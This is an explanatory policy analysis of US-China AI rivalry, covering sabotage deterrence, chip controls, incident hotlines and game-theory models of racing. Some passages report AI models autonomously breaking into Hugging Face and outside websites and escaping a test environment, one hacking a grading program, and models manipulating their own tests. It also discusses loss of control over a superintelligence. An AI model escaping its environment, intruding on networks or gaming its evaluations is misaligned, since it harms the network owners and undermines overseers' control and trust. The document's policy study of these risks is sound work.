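The largest data centers are easy to find, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that a single flaw in a phone or a workplace messaging program would be enough to spy on most AI companies. It is harder to know what happens inside a data center, because the chips that serve customers one day can do AI research the next. A company could also approach superintelligence through many small advances, none of which seemed to justify an attack. A government would have no signal as clear as a missile launch to act on, which is also a problem for Plan A's threat to destroy data centers.

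The proposed remedy is more transparency. A country that feared sabotage would have a reason to admit inspectors, who could confirm that its data centers were not training a dangerous model. AI systems might eventually carry out some inspections and report only whether the site had obeyed the rules, which would protect the site's secrets. For these measures to work, the governments would have to agree on at least a few things, including what counts as dangerous, so the deterrence plan still depends partly on the kind of negotiation it was meant to avoid.

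A rival might not be able to disable an AI project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI systems might do research so fast that a decade of progress took a year. At that speed, if a rival needed three months to discover a project, decide what to do and attack, the project would by then have made what used to be 30 months of progress. An attack might also only delay the project. The paper's model is Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. It destroyed about a thousand centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and later operated many more.

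Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a government tried to protect its data centers by building them underground, construction would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage the site before it was finished. They want both governments to promise not to fortify data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972.

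Threats of sabotage work better against one protected site than against many ordinary ones. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centers as China. If developers could move their work between data centers, China would have to disable far more of them than the United States would. AI may also make computer systems easier to defend. Anthropic reports that developers of the Firefox web browser, using its Mythos model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Attackers can use such models too, so either side could gain the advantage. If defenders gained it, a government that wanted to stop a project might have to bomb it.

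The threat behind MAIM may be harder to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because a government would have to strike first, perhaps against a nuclear power, based on its own guess about where an AI project is heading. Governments have held back in similar cases. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s but did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

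A secret cyberattack is less likely to start a war, but it makes a poor threat. Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge. A government can make its threat more believable by showing how it could get into a rival's data center, but this helps the rival keep it out. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the two governments state in advance which acts would lead to which kinds of attack, and build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. These steps would reduce the danger of a misunderstanding, but they wouldn't prove that either side could carry out its threat.

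American companies do not act as if they expect sabotage. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI was starting to build better AI across the industry, and several companies have publicly discussed this work. China may not yet consider it dangerous enough to attack. But if deterrence begins only when the work is much further along, governments will have the least time to make it succeed.

Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression, while Hendrycks and colleagues think China would attack rather than accept a large disadvantage. China has so far tolerated an American lead of six months to a year. Nobody knows how it would respond to a two-year lead in far more powerful AI.

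### Does pressure lead to a deal or to more Chinese chips?

Opponents of tighter controls, including Jensen Huang, the former head of Nvidia, argue that such controls push China to build its own chips sooner, and that selling American chips would keep China dependent. Rhodium Group has estimated the effects of two policies. One would make deals with China and let Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud providers. The other would enforce controls strictly and withdraw licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 chip. The table shows how many times larger American computing capacity would be in 2030 than the capacity available to Chinese companies under each policy.

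| American policy | If China's chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If China's production grows slowly under both policies, strict enforcement more than triples the American advantage, a gain worth about 13 months by the formula above. If production grows quickly under both, strict enforcement is worth less than six months. But if strict enforcement causes production to grow quickly rather than slowly, the United States has five times China's capacity under either policy and gains nothing in 2030 from being strict.

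China's behavior so far suggests that it would build its own chip industry with or without US export controls. Anthropic points out that Beijing's large investments in chips began years before the 2022 controls. Beijing also kept to this course when Washington relaxed them. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue. By the following month, ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* reports, China's internet regulator had again told companies not to buy Nvidia's chips.

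In December Trump offered more powerful chips for a 25% share. *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favors strict controls, cites reports that Chinese authorities would limit purchases and exclude the chips from subsidies. These reports are evidence against Huang's view that sales would keep China dependent. They also weaken the case for trading chips for restraint, because the Chinese government does not seem to value American chips very highly.

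Chinese companies value restricted American chips much more than Beijing does. Anthropic quotes an executive at one of China's largest cloud companies who called the effect of supplying them "huge, really huge," and many firms have gone to great trouble to obtain them. Chip controls therefore mostly pressure companies, which cannot sign a treaty. Controls on chipmaking equipment may give Washington more influence over Beijing, because China cannot become self-sufficient in advanced chips without machines and high-speed memory that it still struggles to make.

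Tighter controls have not stopped the American and Chinese governments from talking. Days before Trump left for Shenzhen in November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese developers' ability to rent American computing capacity in overseas data centers. Rhodium Group calls the rule the department's biggest move on technology controls of Trump's second term. Xi still met Trump, but the meeting produced no limits on AI development.

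It did little to test bargaining from strength, because negotiators had kept chip controls out of the AI talks in September. The administration has sold China access to chips for a share of the revenue, but it has not publicly offered that access in exchange for limits on AI. Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely continue to waver between deals and enforcement, partly because it fears Chinese retaliation, while Beijing keeps building its own chip supply.

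## The case for small parallel steps and crisis channels

Two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Bessent dismissed a joint pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Some specialists on China agree that a binding limit is not achievable for now, but think the two governments can reduce the danger without one. Each would make its own AI safer for its own reasons, share some of what it learned, and warn the other about serious accidents.

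### AI safety in parallel

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this "AI safety in parallel" and expects each government to make its most important decisions at home. A model that escapes its developer's control endangers the country that built it, so both governments have reason to test models and require safeguards whatever the other does. Both have started to act. In June 2026 a US export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. According to Brookings, the government later let Fable return but restricted the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. China makes developers register and test their models, and Sheehan thinks it has done so without dramatically slowing innovation.

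The two countries would then exchange what they know. American researchers have worked longer on tests for dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen or evading a human operator. Chinese officials know more about running a system of AI regulation. Sharing some of these tests is risky, because a good test for an ability can show people how to build that ability. Sheehan's rule is to share only what helps safety much more than capability. A technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary.

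None of this needs a treaty, because neither side's safety work depends on a promise from the other. Sheehan thinks improving both countries' ability to build AI safely matters far more than getting them to adopt the same rules. Talking also gives each government some idea of what the other is doing. Without that, leaders will assume their rival has abandoned safety to win. American officials could not simply believe a Chinese official who said China took a risk seriously, but after a few hours of technical discussion they could probably tell whether anyone had thought hard about it.

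That would be evidence of understanding, not intent. The exchange might also confirm each side's fears. In a count cited by Jewish World Review, the Beijing consultancy Concordia found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluations with any release over the past year.

Sheehan would reject an offer from China to do more safety work in return for looser chip controls, because a government that makes its AI safer only as a concession will do it badly. This reasoning rules out other people's proposals to trade access or chips for restraint.

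### An exchange without a negotiation

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander take the same view in the Brookings commentary. Their proposed agenda covers three risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test for and reduce these risks. The talks would exclude export controls and Chinese access to American models, and American officials would not press China to give up open-source models.

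Advocates of small parallel steps cite as a model the 2024 statement by the United States and China that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each government already intended to keep that control, so diplomats only had to negotiate when and how to say so. Advocates cite the official AI talks in Geneva that year as a warning. The United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion turned to complaints about trade.

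The wider rivalry still affects talks with a narrow agenda. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a session. In November the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented computing capacity days before Trump and Xi met.

Parallel rules could eventually affect what companies can sell. In *How the US and China Can Step Back*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes that a neutral body write safety standards and that auditors certify models against them before release. The United States could require the websites and cloud companies that distribute Chinese open models to carry only certified ones. The Center for American Progress points out that Chinese open models now face fewer restrictions in the United States than American models do, because Washington has exempted them from its framework for reviewing frontier AI.

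### What counts as an incident, and who calls whom

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed a crisis line two years before the two governments agreed to create one. Such a line is needed mainly because an accident can look like an attack. If an AI system malfunctions and breaks into a foreign power company, the victim's government may have little time to work out whether the intrusion was deliberate.

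The existing lines between Washington and Beijing have a poor record. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, recall that calls went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Calls on the defense ministries' telephone link require 48 hours' notice. Elmgren and Koh therefore want a separate civilian channel, which officials would keep in working order by using it for routine exchanges.

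They define an incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude attacks clearly carried out by a government, which other channels should handle. A short memo, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, would instead have each government report any incident that killed or seriously harmed more than one person, cost more than $200,000, or disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour.

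The table applies both definitions to two real events from 2026 and three invented ones.

| Event | Reportable by damage done? | Reportable by urgency of response? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks into an American company and takes some data and passwords | Only if the losses exceed $200,000 | Probably not |
| An AI agent enters an Australian portal for health statistics | Probably not | Probably not |
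| Criminals steal the weights of a frontier model | Not until someone does harm with it | Yes |
| A faulty AI system cuts power to a city for two hours | Yes | Yes |
| A government uses AI to attack foreign ports | Yes | No, other channels handle it |

The two real events are the closest AI systems have come to acting on their own against outside networks, but either definition could miss them because they did little damage. A rule that covered behavior would catch them, for example by requiring notice whenever a model left its test environment and entered a foreign network, even if it did no damage.

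The developer would warn its own government, which would warn the other government, which would warn the people who run the affected networks. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department send and receive messages for the United States, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests frontier models. China's foreign ministry could do the same with help from the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither government yet has an institution that combines the necessary technical, security and diplomatic authority.

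Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose adding a standing forum where officials would agree on definitions and procedures before any incident and review each one afterward. They base the idea partly on the two militaries' regular talks on encounters at sea. EconoTimes reported in *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) that the channel still did not exist by mid-November. It also reported plans to exchange methods for testing advanced models, much as Sheehan recommends.

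### A worked case: a model attacks foreign networks

The incident that alarmed Amodei shows how slowly such news can travel. Over the weekend of July 11, 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 16, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack. The company did not know whose system it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that the models were its own. They had apparently been loose online for days before anyone intervened, according to Tom's Hardware.

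Suppose the victim had been a Chinese bank. For ten days, Chinese investigators would have known only that an unusually capable AI had entered the bank's network, perhaps from American servers. The memo's 48-hour deadline, which runs from the incident, might have passed before OpenAI noticed anything. A workable deadline would have to run from discovery.

A useful notice would identify the model and explain how it escaped, whether anyone had contained it, and what it had been looking for. At Hugging Face, the intruder browsed cybersecurity datasets and didn't look for anything a human attacker could sell. With such details, Chinese officials could block the traffic, search other networks for the same intruder and hold off on retaliation. They might also help, since Hugging Face contained the attack with an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

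They would still have to decide whether to believe the notice, because a government could pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. Let p be the chance that the intrusion was an accident, as Beijing would judge it before hearing anything. Let r be the chance that Washington would report a real accident in time, and f the chance that it would send a false notice to cover an attack. After a notice, the chance of an accident is:

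p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

If no notice comes, it is:

p × (1 − r) ÷ (p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × (1 − f))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an incident is equally likely to be an accident or an attack, and that a government would send a notice calling it an accident after 80% of real accidents and 20% of attacks. A notice would then raise the chance that the incident was an accident to 80%, and silence would lower it to 20%. Silence looks more suspicious when the channel seems more reliable. This is dangerous if companies do not tell their government about accidents, because the government cannot then report them. If Beijing believed that Washington would report 80% of accidents but the true figure was 30%, Beijing would mistake the other 70% for probable attacks.

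Each government therefore needs to make its developers report quickly, and to be honest with the other government about how much it can see. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start on the channel anyway because the risks are growing faster than the institutions.

### Warning signs that trigger a brake

An incident channel works only after something has gone wrong. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two governments agree in advance on signs that a dangerous ability is near and on how they will respond. If progress toward such an ability outpaced safeguards, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development. They would not need to agree on how fast AI should progress in general, or share any values beyond wanting to avoid a catastrophe.

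The signs could include:

- AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research without human help
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their own tests
- rapid progress toward dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in the compute a developer uses
- methods that make it much harder for people to see what AI systems are doing

This would restrain development, so it goes well beyond what Sheehan and Brookings propose. It is also easier for governments to sign than an immediate slowdown, because neither side gives anything up on the day of the agreement.

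But some of the signs have arguably appeared already, such as the AI-driven speed-up in research and the attempt to hack a grading program that Amodei described in September. The two governments would have to slow development immediately or set the thresholds above today's level. If they set them higher, they would be bargaining over how much further AI may advance, which is close to the argument about speed that Wagman hopes to avoid.

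Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that governments are better off complying. Wagman once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. Banks are warier of payments from countries on the task force's public lists, even though its standards are not a treaty. It is hard to see who could put similar pressure on the United States or China.

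### Agreeing before the capability exists

Some arms-control specialists want rules even earlier, before anyone has the technology. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Arms Control Today, 2026) describes an initiative whose organizers argue that governments, companies and security experts must shape AI before today's choices limit later ones. Until a capability exists, no army or industry depends on it. Neither rival knows which of them would gain more from it, so an equal rule may look fair to both.

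Perry World House (2026), from a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the usual obstacles to agreement real but "frequently overstated". Governments want to keep their options open while a technology is young, and it may change too fast for any rule to stay relevant. But armies take years to absorb a new tool into their training and doctrine, so rules agreed now could still influence how they use AI. Commercial companies also publish many of their standards and testing methods, which negotiators can refer to without exposing secret programs.

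This is a good argument about the military uses of AI that the project studies, such as nuclear command. It is weaker for an intelligence explosion, because the companies that build the AI already use it for research and do not need years to adopt it.

Past arms bans have had mixed results. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to station nuclear weapons in orbit, before either had done so, and the ban has held. They gave up little, since missiles on the ground could reach the same targets. In 1899 governments banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. By the time they tried to renew the ban in 1907, aircraft looked useful, and France, Germany and Russia refused to sign. Superintelligence looks more like aircraft than like orbital weapons, because the rival governments expect advanced AI to bring great advantages.

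### Do small steps lead to larger ones?

Of these measures, only Wagman's brakes slow AI development. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. They can't be enforced, but they could keep a misunderstanding from starting a war, which is reason enough to have them. They would do little against an AI that escaped unnoticed.

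Supporters reply that a later limit would need the same habits and tools. Negotiators cannot cap a dangerous ability until they agree on how to test for it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for the two governments to develop a habit of talking, and ChinaTalk suggests information sharing that requires little from either side at first but "ratchets up into genuine technical and political cooperation". MIRI's staged plan for a halt begins with similar measures. The Center for American Progress proposes operating the "AI red phone" alongside a working group on pacing, so that talks about a slowdown need not wait for trust to grow.

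The Cold War offers some support for starting with small steps. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and banned most nuclear tests that August, though they did not agree to limit their missiles until 1972. The record between the United States and China is less encouraging. Their militaries have had an agreement on maritime talks since 1998, but the two countries have never agreed to limit their forces.

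Skeptics fear that small steps will take the place of restraint, because a president who can point to a dialogue and a hotline will face less pressure to do anything harder while the race continues. Some supporters favor these steps for that reason. *AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, an American think tank that opposes limits on AI companies, recommends crisis channels because they would not constrain American development. It warns that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks.

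The best evidence for Sheehan's approach is that the few real slowdowns of 2026 came from domestic decisions that no treaty required. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in July after their models hacked outside websites. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in September, during a review of its agents' behavior, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, then delayed the release of another model because its researchers had safety concerns. But after the July pauses, the companies had largely resumed training once they had strengthened their safeguards, and a company that stops alone must worry about its competitors.

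Sheehan concedes that parallel steps may not be enough, in which case the two countries would have to adapt quickly. They could do that only if they already had a way to check compliance with a limit. The monitoring equipment that Plan A relies on is not ready, and neither Sheehan's exchanges nor the Brookings agenda includes work on it. Governments could start that work now, separately and without promising to slow down.

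## What game theory says about each side's interest in restraint

How closely two governments need to watch each other depends on whether either would want to cheat. If both would rather stop than race, inspectors mainly have to reassure them. If each would race as soon as the other stopped, inspectors have to catch cheating early enough that it isn't worth trying. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can distinguish these situations and show which beliefs lead to each.

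### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did. In an assurance game, each side prefers to stop if it is sure the other will, and to race if it expects the other to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable, because neither side gains by changing course alone.

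Suppose the United States and China each decide once, without seeing the other's decision. To each of them, sole victory is worth 1, a shared outcome 0.5 and defeat 0. If anyone races, there is a probability p of a disaster that leaves both with 0. If both race, each wins equally often. A government's payoffs are:

| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.5 | 0 |
| Race | 1 − p | 0.5(1 − p) |

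If the rival races, a country does better by racing too, unless disaster is certain. If the rival stops, the country does better by racing only when p, the probability that racing leads to disaster, is below 0.5. The two countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma when p is below 0.5 and in an assurance game when it is above.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise is not enough, because a government gains by breaking it even when it trusts the other side completely. The simplest penalty is that the victim starts racing too. If the victim discovers the cheating in time with probability v, cheating yields:

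(1 − v)(1 − p) + v × 0.5(1 − p)

Cheating is worth less than complying, which is worth 0.5, when v > (1 − 2p) ÷ (1 − p). In an assurance game, neither government gains by cheating if its rival complies, but a government may doubt that its rival will. If it could not find out in time whether its rival had stopped, and it puts the chance of that at q, it should stop when q > (1 − p) ÷ p.

| Probability of disaster | Game | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating | Trust needed if cheating would go unseen |
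|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Prisoner's dilemma | 89% | No level is enough |
| 30% | Prisoner's dilemma | 57% | No level is enough |
| 60% | Assurance game | None | 67% |
| 80% | Assurance game | None | 25% |

Whether a deal needs enforcement or only reassurance thus depends on what governments believe about the risk. Reassurance can still be hard to provide. At 60% risk, a government should race if it thinks its rival is as likely to race as to stop. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) also finds that mutual racing stays stable even where cooperation is possible.

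The example assumes that both governments prefer joint restraint to a mutual race, but joint restraint also delays the benefits of AI. If a successful AI added 0.2 to both countries' payoffs, whoever built it, a mutual race would be worth 0.7(1 − p). That exceeds the 0.5 from joint restraint when p is below about 29%, and neither government would then want an agreement, a situation game theorists call deadlock. The White House's AI Action Plan, which proposes no joint limits, fits this case best.

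### How bad would a disaster be?

The 50% threshold in the example holds only if a disaster is no worse than defeat. The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* criticizes the commentator Hunter Ash for relying on a similar figure. Ash argued that nuclear deterrence works because each country can strike back, but a country that had stopped building AI would have nothing to strike back with. He concluded that stopping would make sense only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%".

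The essay measures every payoff from the outcome in which nobody builds superintelligence. If winning is a gain of W and a disaster is a loss of D, the prisoner's dilemma turns into an assurance game at:

p = W ÷ (W + D)

When the gain and the loss are equal, this gives 50%. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, it gives 10%, and at 99 times it gives 1%. The answer therefore depends on both what leaders value and what they expect. One reader suggested that a leader who hoped superintelligence would conquer aging might put a very high value on building it quickly.

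Fear of defeat does not determine whether the governments face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because a government that is sure its rival has stopped cannot lose to it. But it does increase the trust a government needs before it stops. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a treaty would be unstable because breaking out of it would be too easy. That risk remains in an assurance game, but inspectors could help reduce it.

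The essay assumes that only the first superintelligence matters. If instead each country's project carries an independent risk of disaster, joining a race adds to the danger. In that case, if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a government should stop once the risk from each project exceeds about 11%, even if its rival carries on.

### When rivals know each other's strength

So far p has been fixed, but developers can choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that trade safety for speed. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's enmity is how much it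 minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

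Less enmity makes the race safer, and so does a higher maximum skill level, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. More knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous. Two teams that know they are close in skill can tell that cutting corners would change the result, while a team that knows nothing, even about its own skill, cannot. At full enmity, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.2 and so accepts an 80% risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own skill, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. The exception in the table is that when enmity is moderate and skill counts for little, two teams that know each other's skill are safer than two that know only their own.

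This warning applies less to the openness that many proposals call for than to two close rivals that show each other what their best AI systems can do without accepting any limits. The teams in the model cannot make agreements, and they use what they learn about a rival only to decide how much risk to take. Inspections under a treaty would also show whether the rival was keeping to a limit, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of the trust an agreement needs.

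The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If two countries have scores kᵢ and kⱼ, the first wins with probability:

e^(m × kᵢ) ÷ (e^(m × kᵢ) + e^(m × kⱼ))

Here m is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a small lead brings victory. Suppose two countries are equally capable and one lowers its safety level by 0.1. That country wins 65% of the time when m is 6 and 99% of the time when m is 50. Decisive races are usually more dangerous because a country gains more by lowering its safety level. In the paper's main example, public knowledge of both countries' capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6, and more dangerous when m is above that.

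Whether openness helps depends partly on how decisive a lead in AI would be. If an intelligence explosion turned a lead of a few weeks into dominance, decisiveness (m) would be very high. If companies and armies needed years to put better models to use, it would be much lower. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging decisiveness by how certain people are about the path to the technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well when it would have a bomb. It had begun to keep its research secret, and it later spent far more on the project and took greater risks.

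The paper's history of the missile race is less convincing. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its progress, and American officials, who believed they were far behind, rushed to build missiles. The paper suggests that accurate information might have prevented this race. Yet the United States kept building after it learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union only four. By 1965 it had built more than 1,000.

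### Short races and long ones

A race may have many steps, each offering some gain. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulated 100 players who race in pairs toward a large prize and learn by copying those who do well. A careless player moves s times as fast as a careful one but has probability r of losing its gains to a setback.

When the prize is large and close, the players as a group do better with everyone careful if r > 1 − 1/s. But careful behavior spreads only if:

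r > 1 − 1/(3s)

If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, players become careless although all would gain from caution, so regulation helps. Above 78%, players become careful without regulation. Below 33%, the extra speed is worth the risk even for the group, and regulation only delays the benefits. If the prize is distant and players earn a steady income along the way, they choose caution at levels of risk where they would be careless in a short race.

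The second formula closely resembles the trust calculation in the two-country example. With no speed advantage (s = 1), it gives 67%, which is also the risk at which a government should stop if it thinks its rival is equally likely to stop or race.

Players need many races to learn by imitation, but a race to superintelligence might happen only once. The basic model also puts the whole setback on the careless player. Han and colleagues report that their thresholds hold when the racers share the damage, but the players in their model can lose only earnings, not their lives. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), a follow-up on rewards and punishments, treats the danger as falling more on individual developers and users than on everyone. That assumption may suit medical software or self-driving cars, but people fear that superintelligence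 would endanger everyone.

According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), punishing all unsafe behavior also suppresses useful innovation where the risk is low. Punishing only players who had voluntarily promised to be safe greatly reduced unsafe behavior where that was needed, without suppressing useful innovation elsewhere. A treaty whose members accept penalties when they join would work similarly.

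*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organization RAND, models two countries that repeatedly choose a normal or accelerated pace until one of them develops AGI. If one accelerates, the other can punish it by accelerating permanently. This threat can sustain cooperation if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and normal development benefits both countries more in the meantime. Once AGI might arrive in the next round, there may be no time left for punishment. By this reasoning, a deal would be easier to sustain if governments made it well before superintelligence was close. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that build up over time and finds that these too could make cooperation possible.

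### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, do not try to estimate p. They start from what someone must believe in order to favor a race, namely that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and care most about survival. They argue that anyone who believes both should also expect a race to be extremely dangerous, for three reasons:

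- A rival would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded, as Hendrycks and colleagues also argue.
- If the developers lost control of an AI that could overcome any army, it would threaten them as well. To give a decisive advantage, its abilities would also have to grow very fast, which is when control is hardest.
- Whoever commanded such an AI could overpower their own country's institutions. A race to protect American democracy might end it.

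They conclude that the situation is an assurance game, or "trust dilemma" in their terms, and that verification could be "far from perfect" and still work. How imperfect it could be depends on the payoffs. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and a country that stops alone gets 0. These are the payoffs of the two-country example at p = 0.9, multiplied by 20. With them, a government would need to be only 11% confident that its rival would cooperate, compared with 67% at p = 0.6.

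If each of the three dangers had an independent 21% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be 51%, just enough for an assurance game. But a leader may not count all three as disasters. The president or party chief who would command the AI might see concentrated power as part of the prize, and China has no liberal democracy to lose. The risk of war depends on a rival's willingness to attack, and China has so far tolerated an American lead. That risk could still grow in a crisis. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a confrontation over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

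Katzke and Futerman also show how a government could race even though it feared extinction. Suppose the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. An agreement that brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would reverse that choice. This argument is stronger than the claim that racing is always self-defeating, because negotiators can use it to work out how much an agreement has to achieve.

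### Unequal rivals, many firms and leaders who disagree

Most of these models treat the two countries as equals, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one to be ahead. In its model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. During a pause, both countries work with maximum safety, and one of them still wins in the end. When there is little uncertainty and the winner takes the whole prize, two equal rivals can sustain a joint pause if the harm from a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times the value of a safe victory, with defeat valued at 0.

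A gap between the two countries changes their interests in opposite ways. If the leader would win 90% of the time at equal levels of caution, it should pause even alone once C reaches about 1. The follower should keep racing until C reaches about 3.7, because the leader's pause gives it its best chance to overtake. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when countries deploy a technology before learning to make it safe, finds more restraint among moderate rivals. A follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. *The IAEA Solution* considers a trade in which the follower gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the prize is large, this trade prevents a race only for certain sizes of gap.

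The loser of a race may still get part of the prize. If the lone winner in the two-country example got 0.7 and the loser 0.3, the assurance game would begin at p = 29% instead of 50%. In the models of Roussel and colleagues and of RAND, too, a smaller advantage for the winner makes restraint easier. A country that expects to profit from a rival's AI by copying it or using it widely has less reason to insist on being first, and perhaps less reason to want its rival to stop.

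Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their firms. If firms act on their own, their race can be more dangerous than one between two states. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, going from two teams to five, at a maximum capability of 2 and full enmity, raises the risk of disaster from 42% to 67% when every team's capability is public. Suppose ten companies each run an independent 7% risk of disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 52%, but a company that stopped alone would lower it only to 48% and might lose its business. A government could therefore have good reason to want an agreement even if every firm it regulates would rather keep going. Elections add to this problem, because a president may care more about the next vote than about a risk some years away.

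The two governments may also disagree about p. If Washington thinks it is 70% and Beijing thinks it is 30%, Beijing gains by racing whatever Washington does. Washington would like to stop, but it can foresee that Beijing will race, so it should race too. The less worried government therefore determines the outcome in this example. Similarly, in a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a country that fears a disaster becomes less careful when its rival fears one less. To prevent a race, Washington would have to persuade Beijing that the danger was greater, or pay for enforcement that Washington did not need for itself.

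### What would show which game the two countries are playing?

In both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, a government that expects its rival to race should race too. The fact that both countries are racing is therefore little evidence of which game they are in. Bessent's remark that the United States can't pause because the Chinese won't is also consistent with both. The games differ in how each government would act if it were sure that the other had stopped.

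A short, reversible trial would provide some evidence of each government's interests. The two governments could cap the size of training runs for three months while inspectors watched the largest data centers. A government that wanted reassurance should be willing to extend the trial if the other complied, while one in a prisoner's dilemma would look for ways around the cap. Anthropic's six-week delay in late 2026 was not such a test, because it involved a single company and no inspections.

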